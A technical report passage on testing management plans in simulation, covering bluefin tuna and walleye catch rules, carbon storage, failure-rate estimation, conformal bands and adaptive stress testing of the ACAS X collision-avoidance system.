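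These tests can still miss an important uncertainty. Punt and colleagues recommend a range of models wide enough that later information narrows it. For Pacific sardine, new information instead changed the estimated link between the environment and breeding success, and managers had to revise a tested rule they had used from 1998 to 2012. Punt and colleagues also cite critics who find the choice of uncertainties often arbitrary, and accept that a poor evaluation can be less useful than a conventional stock assessment followed by case-by-case advice.

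### Southern bluefin tuna

Southern bluefin is the only one of the seven major tuna species listed as endangered, according to Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share of southern bluefin* (2025). The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) has set its catch limits with simulation-tested rules since 2011. The original rule needed an aerial survey of young fish. When the survey ended, the commission had to develop a replacement, the Cape Town Procedure, which it adopted in 2019. In 2007, Rademeyer and colleagues had recommended loss of monitoring data as one of the robustness tests for such rules.

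The Cape Town Procedure uses three inputs: genetic tagging of two-year-old fish, the catch rates of Japanese longline vessels, and a genetic estimate of the number of adults (CCSBT, 2025). The genetic estimate is based on how often sampled fish are close relatives, because two samples are more likely to be related when there are fewer adults. The central set of operating models includes plausible amounts of unreported catch (CCSBT, 2025), so the scientists tuned the rule on the assumption that some fishing is illegal.

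The aim is at least a 50 percent chance that the stock's capacity to reproduce will exceed 30 percent of its initial level by 2035. The 2026 assessment put it at 28 percent, with a range of 21 to 37 percent, compared with 23 percent in 2023. CCSBT reports that the latest projections reach the target by 2028. The commission has set a limit of 23,647 tonnes a year for 2027 to 2029, up from 20,647. The 3,000-tonne increase is the largest the procedure allows in one step. The commission kept to this limit although an unusually high catch rate in 2025 fell outside the conditions the scientists had tested. CSIRO (2025) explains that this kind of event triggers a review of the rule's advice.

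It is unclear how much of the recovery is due to the procedure. The stock has grown while the procedure was in force, and fishing pressure, the one thing a catch rule controls, is now about 55 percent of the level that would give the maximum sustainable yield. Glen Holmes of the Pew Charitable Trusts told Mongabay that the procedure was the "gold standard" for tuna. But the stock reached its low point in the 2000s, before the first tested rule. Good breeding years may have helped, and fleets may have helped by catching less than they were allowed. CCSBT puts the reported catch for 2025 at 18,891 tonnes, well below the limit.

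As with the Tallapoosa River, there is no second case for comparison. The 28 percent is also a model estimate, and the bottom of its range is 21 percent, the same as in 2023. It seems fair to credit the procedure with keeping catches low enough for the stock to grow, but the evidence does not show that a simpler rule with similar limits would have done worse.

### Atlantic and Pacific bluefin tuna

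The Atlantic case is harder because two breeding stocks, an eastern and a western, mix at sea. A boat off North America may catch fish born in the Mediterranean. The operating models divided the ocean into seven areas and simulated fish moving between them. Their main uncertainties included the disputed surge of young fish in the 1990s. After the testing, scientists presented two final candidates, and the member governments adopted one, called BR, in 2022. ICCAT says it has used BR to set catches since 2023.

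The rule uses only indices of abundance, such as surveys and catch rates, so it doesn't require an estimate of the total number of fish each year. For 2026 to 2028 it led to limits of 48,403 tonnes in the east, up 19.3 percent, and 3,081.6 tonnes in the west, up 13 percent, according to ICCAT (2025).

In July 2026 ICCAT's scientists provisionally concluded that neither stock had undergone overfishing between the procedure's adoption and 2024. They put the probability of overfishing in 2024 at 1.8 percent in the east and below 1 percent in the west. The eastern spawning stock had grown by about 21 percent in four years, but the number of young fish entering the stock had fallen by about 30 percent compared with the previous four. That decline could leave fewer adults in later years.

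Little of the Atlantic recovery can be due to the procedure. World Fishing's *ICCAT boosts EU bluefin tuna quota* quotes the European fisheries commissioner, Costas Kadis, as saying that the stock was close to depletion almost 20 years ago. The stock grew by 21 percent over four years, and the procedure governed only two of them. Growth of that size cannot turn a nearly depleted stock into one that supports a catch of 48,000 tonnes, so most of the recovery must have come earlier. So far, ICCAT can fairly claim only that the rule has not led to overfishing.

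The scientists also tried a new model that follows both stocks together, using tags, genetics and a separate estimate of western adults. Such a model could provide an independent check that the ten eastern models cannot, but this one did not fit the data acceptably because the different kinds of data conflicted. ICCAT wants a simpler version that could replace the old operating models in time for the next round of the procedure, planned by 2028.

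Imperfect implementation is now in dispute. The United States intends to count only commercial catches against its western quota and to report recreational catches separately. The European Union objects that the procedure's limit covers all fish killed by fishing. If the recreational catch comes on top of a fully used quota, total catches will exceed that limit. The simulations cover this case only if they included an overrun of that size.

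Pacific bluefin recovered without a tested procedure. De Augustinis (2026), in *Pacific bluefin tuna will get some help as countries agree to new*, reports that the stock had fallen to 2.6 percent of its historic size a decade ago and has since grown substantially under a rebuilding plan. The Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission did not adopt a long-term harvest strategy, with automatic cuts if the stock declines again, until September 2026. This weakens any argument that the other two tunas recovered because their rules came from simulation, since strict catch limits can rebuild a stock by themselves. The advantage of a tested rule may appear later, when the stock is healthy and governments want to catch more.

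The Pacific negotiations also show how testing can fall behind new proposals. A draft from WCPFC, the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission, records scientists' concern that nobody had run the newly proposed rules through the simulations. Earlier candidates reset the limit every three years and the new ones every two. A shorter cycle should let managers react faster, but this had not been tested. When a joint working group later recommended an interim procedure, observers from Pew urged governments to avoid further ad hoc changes, WCPFC reports. Each late amendment produces a rule slightly different from the one that passed the tests.

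### Learned catch rules for walleye

In an ordinary management strategy evaluation, people propose the candidate rules, so they may miss the best one. In *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design in complex fishery*, Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to search a wider range of rules. They studied walleye, a freshwater fish that anglers catch under special licences in about 30 lakes in Alberta, Canada. In the simulation, one year in 40 produces 10 to 30 times the usual number of young walleye.

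The researchers compared five rules. The simplest takes a constant share of the fish each year. Canada's default rule stops fishing when the stock is very small and raises the share gradually as it grows. A third rule has the same shape, with thresholds that an optimiser chose. The last two are neural networks, one using a survey of the stock's total weight and the other also using the average weight of a fish. The researchers ran each rule through 500 simulations of 1,000 years, for three different goals:

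| Rule | Total catch | Steady catch | Large fish only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant share | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Canada's default | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Default shape, optimised | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Neural network, total weight | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Neural network, total and average weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

The scores are in the model's own units and can be compared only within a column. Individual runs typically varied by 20 to 26 units for the first two goals and by 7 to 13 for the third.

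For total catch and steady catch, a simple rule with well-chosen numbers did at least as well as the neural networks, and managers can read and explain the simple rule. For large fish, the network that also used average weight beat the best of the others by about 30 percent. It left an exceptional year class alone until the fish were large, then took them in a short burst at about 75 percent a year. A rule based only on total weight can't do this, since many small fish can weigh as much as a few big ones.

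Optimisers can miss the best settings, and the one used for this table evidently did. With both thresholds at zero, the default shape becomes a constant share, so the optimised version should score at least 96 for large fish, but it scored 89. The comparison therefore slightly understates what simple rules can do.

The researchers trained and scored the rules in the same model. The 30 percent figure therefore applies to a lake where exceptional years are as frequent as they were in the network's training and where fish grow as modelled. The model includes survey errors of about 10 percent, but it applies the chosen fishing rate exactly. Punt and colleagues do not count an analysis with perfect control of fishing as a management strategy evaluation. Poor control would do more harm to a rule that fishes at 75 percent in a burst than to one that takes 8 percent every year. The next test should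 therefore let anglers exceed the chosen rate, and it should make large year classes rarer.

### Planning carbon storage

Some researchers who wrote on safety validation for aircraft have also planned an environmental operation, the storage of carbon dioxide underground. The operator injects the gas into porous rock beneath a layer that should hold it in. The buoyant gas moves slowly upwards and sideways, and it may escape through a fault. Nobody can see the shape of the rock in advance, so drilling each new well is also a way to measure it.

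Corso, Zechner and colleagues (2021), in *A POMDP Model for Safe Geological Carbon Sequestration*, began with a deliberately simple model. It is a two-dimensional slice of rock in which buoyancy alone moves the gas. The gas fills one pocket under the cap rock, spills into the next and leaks if it reaches a fault at either edge. They tried five plans on ten randomly generated reservoirs:

| Plan | Reservoirs that leaked | Share of capacity filled |
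|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 1 of 10 | 8% |
| Treat one guess at the rock's shape as true | 5 of 10 | 70% |
| Expert rule: measure every third step | 1 of 10 | 82% |
| Planning algorithm, basic belief updating | 2 of 10 | 58% |
| Planning algorithm, improved belief updating | 0 of 10 | 27% |

The last plan had the highest score because the researchers set a heavy penalty for leaks. It stored only a third as much gas as the expert rule, and its safety record was better by only one reservoir in ten, which could easily be chance. The difference between the two versions of the algorithm is clearer. They differ only in how they revise their estimate of the rock after a measurement, yet the basic version's estimates became overconfident and led to two serious leaks. A test of the plan therefore has to include the method that interprets the data, as fisheries scientists also insist.

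In *Optimizing Carbon Storage Operations for Long-Term Safety*, Wang, Corso and colleagues (2023) moved to three dimensions. The algorithm places one monitoring well and then three injection wells. Injection lasts 30 years, and the simulation follows the gas for another 500. A full simulation takes minutes to hours, far too long for an algorithm that has to try many possible futures before each decision. The researchers therefore planned with a surrogate model, a set of neural networks trained to imitate the flow simulator. It runs about a thousand times faster.

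The algorithm was compared with random placement and with experts who chose the injection sites from their knowledge of the geology. Across ten rock maps, the algorithm's plans leaked 87 percent less gas than the experts' plans and trapped 4 percent more. Random placement leaked far more than the experts' plans. Planning without a monitoring well raised the average leak from 0.9 to 1.6 million tonnes.

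Wang and colleagues trained two versions of the surrogate, with typical errors of 2.3 and 3.6 million tonnes in the amount leaked, and the more accurate one led to clearly safer plans. But even 2.3 million tonnes is more than twice the average leak under the algorithm's plan. The surrogate's test cases probably included much leakier layouts, which would inflate that error. Still, a model of this accuracy is more useful for helping a planner avoid bad sites than for confirming that a small leak will stay small.

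Wang and colleagues recommend checking any plan from a surrogate in a more accurate model before anyone uses it. The original flow simulator could reveal errors that the neural networks introduced, but not its own errors, because the networks learned from its output. The simulator and the networks also depend on the same description of the rock, which uses a fixed formula to calculate permeability (how easily fluid flows through the rock) from porosity (the share of the rock that is empty space). The researchers name earthquakes and fractured cap rock among the dangers of injection, but the plan's score counts only where the gas ends up. A stronger test would use another group's simulator, let permeability vary separately from porosity, and track the pressure on the cap rock.

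## Estimating how often the plan will fail

The 8.4 percent failure rate in the previous section came from an exact calculation. Most models are far too large for that, so testers run many rollouts and count the failures. If k of n independent rollouts fail, the estimated rate is k/n. The number of failures follows a binomial distribution with variance np(1 − p), as Mitchell (1997) explains, where p is the model's true failure rate. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and p, is therefore:

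SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With 1,000 rollouts of the reservoir, the standard error is 0.88 percentage points. About 95 percent of estimates lie within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so a tester's estimate would usually be within about 1.7 points of the true 8.4 percent. Halving that margin takes four times as many rollouts.

Estimating the rate of rare failures takes many more rollouts. If the true failure rate is 0.1 percent, a batch of 1,000 rollouts contains one failure on average, and more than a third of such batches contain none. The tester needs about 100,000 rollouts to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the failure rate.

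The number of rollouts needed also depends on how close the failure rate is to the accepted limit. The town's test for the reservoir allowed at most a 1 percent chance of failure within ten years. With independent years and the town served first, the exact chance is 1.36 percent, so the plan should fail the test. But in about one in five batches of 1,000 rollouts, ten or fewer runs would fail, and the plan would seem to pass. About 4,000 rollouts would shrink the margin of error to 0.36 percentage points, the gap between the true rate and the limit. It is safer to pass a plan only if the upper bound on its estimated failure rate is below the limit. After ten failures in 1,000 rollouts, the 95 percent upper bound is about 1.7 percent, so the plan would not pass.

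### When no run fails

If no run fails, the estimate is zero and so is the standard error calculated from it, which is obviously too optimistic. The tester can instead ask how high the true rate could be without making a clean record surprising. The chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a plan passes 20 independent trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 13.9 percent. A plan that fails about one time in seven would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing all 20. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 percent takes 299 trials without a failure, or 473 if one fails. When none of n trials fails, the bound is approximately 3/n.

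| Failure rate | Rollouts for a relative error of 10% | Trials without failure to show the rate is lower |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 29 |
| 1% | 9,900 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99,900 | 2,995 |

The numbers in the last column are much smaller because ruling out a high failure rate takes fewer trials than measuring a low one. The trials must be independent, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but hard in the field. Twenty years without a failure at one reservoir don't count as 20 independent trials, because each year starts with the water left over from the year before.

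### Importance sampling

When ordinary rollouts would take too long, a tester can make failures more common in the simulation and correct for this afterwards. This is importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability of a sequence of disturbances x in the model, and q(x) its probability under the distribution the tester actually samples from. Let f(x) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is:

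(1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

The tester weights each failure by its probability in the model divided by its probability in the sampling. For example, a failure that the sampling made 100 times more likely counts as one hundredth of a failure.

Suppose the tester wants to estimate the chance that the town runs out of water within three years. Starting from a full reservoir, it runs out only after three dry years in a row, which has a probability of 0.1³, or 0.1 percent. The tester simulates dry years with a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.1. One run in eight then fails, and each failure has a weight of (0.1/0.5)³ = 0.008. If 125 of 1,000 runs fail, the estimate is 125 × 0.008 / 1,000, or 0.1 percent, with a standard error of about 8 percent of that rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 143,000 runs to be as precise.

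The gain shrinks as the runs get longer. Over ten years, the same change to the weather makes each run worth only about 12 ordinary ones. Over thirty years, it makes the estimate worse, and 1,000 weighted runs are worth about two ordinary ones. Most of the simulated runs contain far more dry years than the unaltered model would produce and have almost no weight, so a few runs with large weights determine the result. Sandia Labs warns of this problem, called weight degeneracy, in a tutorial on the method. Owen (2018) notes in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give an estimate infinite variance.

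One remedy is to let the distribution from which disturbances are sampled depend on the system's current state. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) do this in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, and argue that earlier methods do not scale to long sequences of decisions. For the reservoir, this could mean making dry years more likely only when storage is already low.

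A sampling distribution that misses a whole way of failing is a worse problem. Over four years, the town can run out of water after three consecutive dry years, but also after a dry year, a normal year and two more dry years. The total probability is 0.28 percent, of which the second pattern contributes 0.09 percentage points. If a tester believes that only unbroken droughts are dangerous and samples only runs with three dry years in a row, the estimate will be 0.19 percent, about a third too low. More runs will not correct the error, and the tester will not see it in the results, because the missing failures are never sampled.

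Including the second pattern only occasionally doesn't help much, because the estimates are correct on average but almost none of them is close to the true rate. If the pattern turns up in one run in 10,000, its weight is 9. About 90 percent of batches of 1,000 runs will not contain it and will still give an estimate of about 0.19 percent. If it appears once in a batch, it adds 0.9 percentage points, which makes the estimate about four times the true rate.

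Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, state that the sampling distribution q(x) must be above zero for every failure possible under the original distribution p(x). Otherwise, sampling can miss some failures completely. They tested their method on a simulated aircraft drifting in gusts towards a runway, a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The chance of landing too far from the centre line is about 4 in 10 trillion, so ordinary sampling would take more than a trillion runs to produce one failure. They first used a learning algorithm to find gusts that push the aircraft off course, then sampled 10 million runs around those gusts, drawing 5 percent of the gusts from the original distribution.

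Lipkis and Agogino's estimate was 19 percent too low, with a standard error of about 42 percent of the estimate. That is impressive for such a rare event, though a regulator might want a narrower range. They also report that the estimates were consistently too low when the algorithm had not finished learning, which makes a plan look safer than it is.

They also suggest running ordinary rollouts to get an upper bound on the failure rate, even if none fails. Ten million clean runs would put the rate below about 3 in 10 million. That bound is nearly a million times the aircraft's true rate, but it would be good enough for most environmental limits. It also does not depend on anyone's guess about how the plan fails.

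### What the let-it-burn simulations revealed

A precise failure rate can still be wrong if the simulator contains a mistake. To find such mistakes, McGregor and colleagues built MDPvis, a visual tool for inspecting rollouts. They developed it for the Deschutes wildfire problem, in which the manager must decide whether to suppress each lightning fire or let it burn. Suppression brings immediate benefits but may increase later risks, partly because unburned vegetation fuels the next fire.

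The simulator combines models of lightning, weather, fire spread and tree growth on a map of about a million cells. According to McGregor and colleagues, one 100-year run can take up to seven hours, so a thousand runs could take a computer more than nine months. To make the tool interactive, the researchers later replaced the simulator with a surrogate that joins short pieces of earlier runs into new ones. The standard error formula gives too small a value for these new runs, because they reuse a limited stock of fires and weather and so are not fully independent.

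In the version Dietterich describes, the user picks a few variables, such as the area burned, and either writes a plan or has an algorithm find one. The system generates 1,000 rollouts and uses a fan chart to show how each variable is distributed in every year. The darkest band surrounds the median, lighter bands mark the other deciles, and the palest area extends to the highest and lowest values. The user can select a group of rollouts, such as those with the largest fires, and look at maps of the forest in each.

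The forestry economists on the team found several serious errors the first time they used the tool:

- Simulated fires did not spread east or south from where they started. On maps of small fires, rectangular areas of felled timber hid the odd shapes. The error became visible when the economists selected the largest fires from 200 runs of 60 years.
- The weather changed with the plan. Both plans under comparison should have faced the same weather, but the choice of action affected how often the program called its random number generator. A manager could have tried plans until one happened to get good weather.
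- The economists could easily beat the optimised plans by adjusting the numbers by hand. The likely cause was a division by zero in the optimiser's importance sampling.

Letting every fire burn scored higher than suppressing every fire, the opposite of usual practice. The economists traced this result to the harvest rules, which allow more felling when trees grow faster, as they do after a large fire. The result could have been due to a flaw in the model, but after trying simulators of other federal land, McGregor and colleagues concluded that it reflected a real trade-off.

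None of these problems would have noticeably affected the standard error. If simulated fires can't spread east, a million rollouts will give a very precise estimate of how often the plan fails in a simulation that doesn't match the real forest.

MDPvis also revealed an error in a widely used collection of test problems. In a simple problem about a car stuck between two hills, a misnamed setting had switched off the random noise, so every rollout was identical. The developers' own displays didn't reveal this because they showed only one rollout at a time.

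The evidence for MDPvis comes from people who helped design it, and they did not compare it with other ways of finding errors. Still, the errors they found were real, and anyone with a simulator can plot the rollouts and inspect the most extreme ones with little effort.

### Prediction intervals for whole runs

In any one year of a fan chart, 80 percent of runs lie between the lowest and highest deciles, but far fewer stay there throughout. If a run's position were independent from year to year, only 11 percent would stay inside the band for ten years. Real runs change position more slowly, so more of them stay inside, but a manager who expects most of them to do so will often be wrong.

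Dietterich and Hostetler (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Markov Decision Process Trajectories*, construct a band that a whole run should stay inside with a chosen probability. The method is a form of conformal prediction, which uses errors on past cases to decide how wide an interval must be for the next one. It requires:

- a fixed plan and a way to generate independent runs of it
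- a distribution of starting states
- a quantity bₜ to follow over time, such as total cost so far or water in storage
- an accepted probability δ that a run leaves the band

The tester divides the runs into three groups and uses the first to fit a preliminary band, from loₜ to hiₜ, that depends on the starting state. In the tamarisk problem, for example, a river with more invaded stretches gets a band with higher costs. The tester uses the second group to estimate σₜ, the typical distance by which runs fall outside this band at each step.

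The third group is for calibration. For each run i, the tester finds its worst escape from the preliminary band, measured in units of σₜ:

cᵢ = maxₜ [ max(0, loₜ − bᵢ,ₜ, bᵢ,ₜ − hiₜ) / σₜ ]

The tester then sorts these scores from smallest to largest. The correction β is the score in position (1 − δ)(N + 1), rounded up, where N is the number of calibration runs. The final band runs from loₜ − βσₜ to hiₜ + βσₜ.

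For example, with 99 calibration runs and δ = 0.1, β is the 90th smallest score. A new run's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the run has at least a 90 percent chance of ranking among the lowest 90 and therefore staying inside the band at every step. This argument does not require a normal distribution or a very large sample. But 99 runs cannot support a guarantee stronger than 99 percent, because there is no score above the 99th to use as the cutoff.

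Dietterich and Hostetler tested the method on a simplified tamarisk problem. Its river has seven stretches, each empty, invaded or occupied by native trees, and a fixed rule decides where to remove tamarisk and plant natives within a budget. The band covers the accumulated cost over 50 steps. They tried four values of δ and four sample sizes, and checked each band on 5,000 new runs. The conformal bands met their target in all 16 combinations, while the uncorrected bands missed it in all 16.

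Some runs will still fall outside a 90 percent band. In one run where costs went well outside the band, six of the seven stretches started out invaded. Native trees died and tamarisk replaced them, and one stretch needed treatment four times before the tamarisk was gone. A manager would need a reserve for such cases or a band with a smaller δ, but the bands widened rapidly as δ fell towards 1 percent.

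In a second test, on simulated battles in the video game StarCraft 2, the basic method met its target in only 6 of 16 combinations. Its guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets a tester might draw, so an unlucky set can give a band that is too narrow. A more cautious version, which replaces β with an upper confidence bound, met the target in all 16. Dietterich and Hostetler recommend at least 500 runs.

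The guarantee also holds only on average over starting states. In the StarCraft test, the runs that left the band clustered in battles where one side began with a large advantage. From one such starting state, 38 percent of runs left a band meant to hold 90 percent of them. The tamarisk problem showed little sign of clustering. But a manager has one river in a known condition, and coverage that is good on average over random rivers may not be good for that one. If the simulator allows it, the tester should start every run from the river's present state, so that the guarantee applies to that state.

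The guarantee covers only new runs from the same simulator or process as the calibration runs. It does not show whether the simulator is accurate. *Will My Robot Achieve My Goals* (Guyer and Dietterich, 2022) uses a related method to raise alarms while a plan is running, and it also assumes that old and new runs come from the same distribution.

In the reservoir example, a tester who calibrates on 10,000 ten-year runs with independent years will almost certainly obtain a 90 percent guarantee against any shortage, because only 8.4 percent of such runs fail. If droughts actually persist from one year to the next, 20.9 percent of runs fail and the guarantee is false. Even a million calibration runs from the same rainfall model would not reveal the error.

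Using real records would avoid dependence on the simulator, but a river usually has only one history, and its years are not interchangeable. *Distributional Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* (2026) adapts the method to a single sequence in which each value depends on the one before. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* extends it to plans with no end date and to data collected under a different plan, which is usually all a manager has before a new plan starts. The first method assumes that the link between one year and the next stays the same over time, which would not be true in a basin where climate change is making droughts longer, even if the record of the past were perfect.

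## Searching for the most likely failures

A failure rate shows how often a plan fails, but a manager who wants to repair the plan needs to know how it fails. If failures are common, random runs produce enough of them to study. A batch of 1,000 reservoir runs, for example, contains about 84 failures, which the tester can check for patterns. If failures are rare or each run takes hours, random runs may not produce any, so the tester has to search for them.

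Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that makes a plan fail. Ritchie Lee of NASA and colleagues describe the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. The search is limited to probable failures because almost every plan fails under bad enough conditions. Ten dry years in a row would empty the reservoir, but the probability of that is one in ten billion, so knowing this helps the manager very little. Importance sampling also makes failures more frequent, but it is used to estimate the failure rate.

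### The objective and the reward

The method treats the choice of disturbances as a decision problem of its own. An algorithm controls the weather, or whatever else is uncertain, and tries to make the plan fail. If xₜ is the disturbance at step t and sₜ is the state of the simulated system, the aim is to

maximise p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ)
subject to the plan failing at step n

A run stops as soon as the plan fails, so n differs from run to run. Lee and colleagues turn this into a problem for reinforcement learning, with a reward in three parts:

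- a bonus B if the run ends in failure
- −d if the run ends without a failure, where d is the miss distance, or how far the plan was from failing
- log p(xₜ | sₜ) for each disturbance along the way

The logarithms turn the product of probabilities into a sum, the kind of quantity that reinforcement learning maximises. The less likely a disturbance is, the more it lowers the score. In the reservoir with independent years, a normal year lowers the score by 0.11 and a dry year by 2.30. The miss distance matters most at the start, when the algorithm has found no failures, because it shows which runs came close to one.

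The bonus has to be large enough for a failure to score higher than a near miss. Suppose d is the smallest amount of water left over in any year. A ten-year run with one dry year leaves at least 1 unit every year and scores −4.25. A run that fails after two dry years scores −4.61 plus the bonus. With a bonus of zero, the search would return the run that didn't fail. A bonus of 10 prevents this. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) instead gives failures a reward of zero and subtracts a large fixed penalty from every run that ends without one, such as 100,000 in a test of a self-driving car at a crosswalk.

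The search gives every failure the same bonus, however bad it is, so a run in which the wetland is 1 unit short counts as much as one in which nobody gets any water. A tester who cares about the difference can define the worse outcome as a separate failure event and search for it on its own.

### Steering a closed simulator through its seeds

Many simulators are closed programs, so a tester can't see their internal state or introduce disturbances directly. But they usually draw their random events from a pseudorandom number generator, which produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same value, or seed. In the method of Lee and colleagues, the search chooses a new seed at every step. The simulator turns the seed into a disturbance, then reports how probable the disturbance was, whether the plan failed and, at the end of the run, how close the plan came to failing. To return to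 an earlier situation, the search restarts the simulator and replays the seeds that led to it.

The algorithm is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the choices it has tried. Each run goes through four stages:

1. Starting from the first step, the algorithm follows the tree. At each point it picks the seed with the highest value of Q + c√(log N / m). Q is the average later reward in runs that used this seed, m is the number of those runs, and N is the number of visits to this point. The second term favours seeds that the algorithm has rarely tried, and c sets its weight.
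2. There are too many seeds to try them all, so the algorithm adds a new one at a point only while the number already there is below kNᵅ. With the published settings, k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, this allows about 25 seeds after 100 visits.
3. When the run reaches a point outside the tree, the algorithm adds that point and completes the run with random seeds.
4. The rewards from the run update the averages along its path.

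After a set number of runs, the algorithm returns the best run it has seen as a list of seeds, which anyone with the simulator can use to replay that run exactly. If the best run contains no failure, the tester can't tell whether the plan is safe from that starting point or the search missed a failure. Formal verification, which checks a mathematical model exhaustively, can prove that no failure exists, but it usually requires a much simpler model.

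Each search covers only one starting point. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) avoided this limit by using a range of starting points to train a neural network with a memory of earlier steps. In their crosswalk simulation, the car could start 26 to 44 metres away. A water manager could use the same approach to cover every possible starting level of the reservoir.

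### The reservoir's likeliest failures

The reservoir is small enough to rank its failures by hand. With independent years and a full reservoir at the start, these are some of the ways the plan can fail the shared test:

| Path to failure | Probability | Two dry years in a row? |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, dry | 0.01 | yes |
| Normal, dry, dry | 0.009 | yes |
| Normal, normal, dry, dry | 0.0081 | yes |
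| Dry, normal, dry, dry | 0.0009 | yes |
| Dry, normal, dry, normal, dry | 0.00081 | no |

A successful search returns the first path. Each normal year before the drought multiplies the probability by 0.9, so the same drought always scores highest when it comes immediately. This happens partly because each run stops at the failure. If the tester scored all ten years instead, a two-year drought with eight normal years would have a probability of 0.0043 whenever it occurred. The bias towards early failures is a problem for environmental plans because gradual harm, such as silting, may take decades to appear. One remedy is to run separate searches for failures in later periods, such as years 11 to 20.

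Koren and colleagues point out that no other single failure is more probable than the most likely one. The combined probability of all failures can still be much higher. The most likely path to failure here has a probability of 1 percent, but the plan fails within ten years in 8.4 percent of runs. The nine paths that consist of normal years followed by two dry ones have a combined probability of 6.1 percent.

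Those nine paths also rank first through ninth. The tenth is dry, normal, dry, dry. The path with no consecutive dry years ties for eleventh, so a manager who asked for the ten most likely failures would not see it. It belongs to a different failure mode, the slow decline seen in the first reservoir example, which accounts for about one failure in 20 over ten years.

### Tests on an aircraft collision avoidance system

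Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it. When two aircraft get too close, ACAS X tells the pilots to climb, descend or level off. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

The researchers took 100 two-aircraft encounters from a statistical model of American radar data, concentrating on those likely to become dangerous. For each one, the search ran 2,000 simulations of up to 50 steps and controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. It found a near collision in 18 of the 100 encounters. Random sampling with the same computing time found none. In a similar test, three aircraft started from an artificial arrangement in which all flew towards one point, and the search found 25 near collisions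 in 100 encounters.

The 18 percent is the share of starting positions from which the search could bring about a near collision, which is very different from the failure rate. In about six million random encounters from the same radar model, a later version of ACAS X had near collisions in 0.017 percent, compared with 0.022 percent for TCAS, the system it was meant to replace. The value attached to each failure path is a probability density over continuous quantities such as acceleration, and was 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one of the two-aircraft failures. It can help to rank failures but does not show how often one will happen.

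Several failures came from bad timing. The simulated pilots took five seconds to react to a first instruction, and during that time the aircraft crossed in altitude. By then, the pilot told to climb was below the other aircraft and climbed towards it. In some three-aircraft encounters, ACAS X gave all three the same instruction, so none gained vertical separation. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and each had received conflicting messages from the other two.

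The developers already knew about this coordination problem, and the ACAS X and TCAS teams were both working on it. The search had therefore found a real flaw without access to the system's internal logic, which is good evidence for the method. Other failures required one pilot to swerve suddenly towards another aircraft just before passing it. ACAS X could prevent some of these by intervening earlier, but it would then give more unnecessary alerts in ordinary flights. Lee and colleagues concluded that designers must weigh the extra alerts against how rare the failures are. A reservoir manager faces a similar trade-off, because holding back water for an extreme drought will cause shortages in ordinary years.

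The search could find only failures that the simulator could produce. The simulated sensors had no noise, and the simulated pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay, so a faulty sensor or a pilot who ignored an instruction could not cause a failure. The researchers reported their results to the development team, and the results became part of the case for certification. RTCA, an American aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X in September 2018.

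### Finding where a new plan does worse

A manager replacing an old plan will want to know what the change could make worse. Differential adaptive stress testing searches for the likeliest disturbances that make the new plan fail while the old one succeeds. It runs two copies of the simulator side by side, one for each plan, and gives both the same seeds. The total reward is

[B if the new plan fails, otherwise −d₁] − [B if the old plan fails, otherwise −d₂] + the log-probabilities from both runs

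A failure under both plans earns nothing from the first two terms, because the bonuses cancel out.

Suppose the reservoir's manager is considering a new plan that also sells 1 unit to farmers in every normal year. An ordinary search would return the same result for the new plan as for the old one, two dry years in a row. The most likely sequence that causes only the new plan to fail is dry, normal, dry, with a probability of 0.009. After the first dry year the reservoir holds 1 unit. Under the old plan it recovers to 2 units in the normal year, but under the new plan the farmers take the extra water, so the reservoir never recovers and any second dry year causes a failure. The chance of failure within ten years is 26.4 percent under the new plan, compared with 8.4 percent under the old one.

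The comparison is fair only if both plans face the same weather, which they did not in McGregor and colleagues' wildfire simulator. Setting a new seed at every step keeps differences in the random numbers from building up, but the tester should still check that the two weather records match.

Lee and colleagues compared a later ACAS X prototype with TCAS, using 2,700 starting encounters in each direction and keeping the ten best paths from each:

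| | Near collisions found | Starting encounters they came from |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 39 | 22 |

The second column is a better guide than the 39 percent difference in near collisions that Lee and colleagues emphasise, because paths from the same start may be nearly identical. Even so, if the two systems were equally prone to such failures, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur about one time in 20. The much larger random simulations are stronger evidence that ACAS X is safer overall.

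The differential search was more useful for showing the new system's main trade-off. ACAS X waits longer before alerting pilots, which helped cut alerts by about half in one large set of simulated encounters. When aircraft are climbing or descending very fast, that delay can leave too little time to avoid a collision.

### Thousands of failures, few problems

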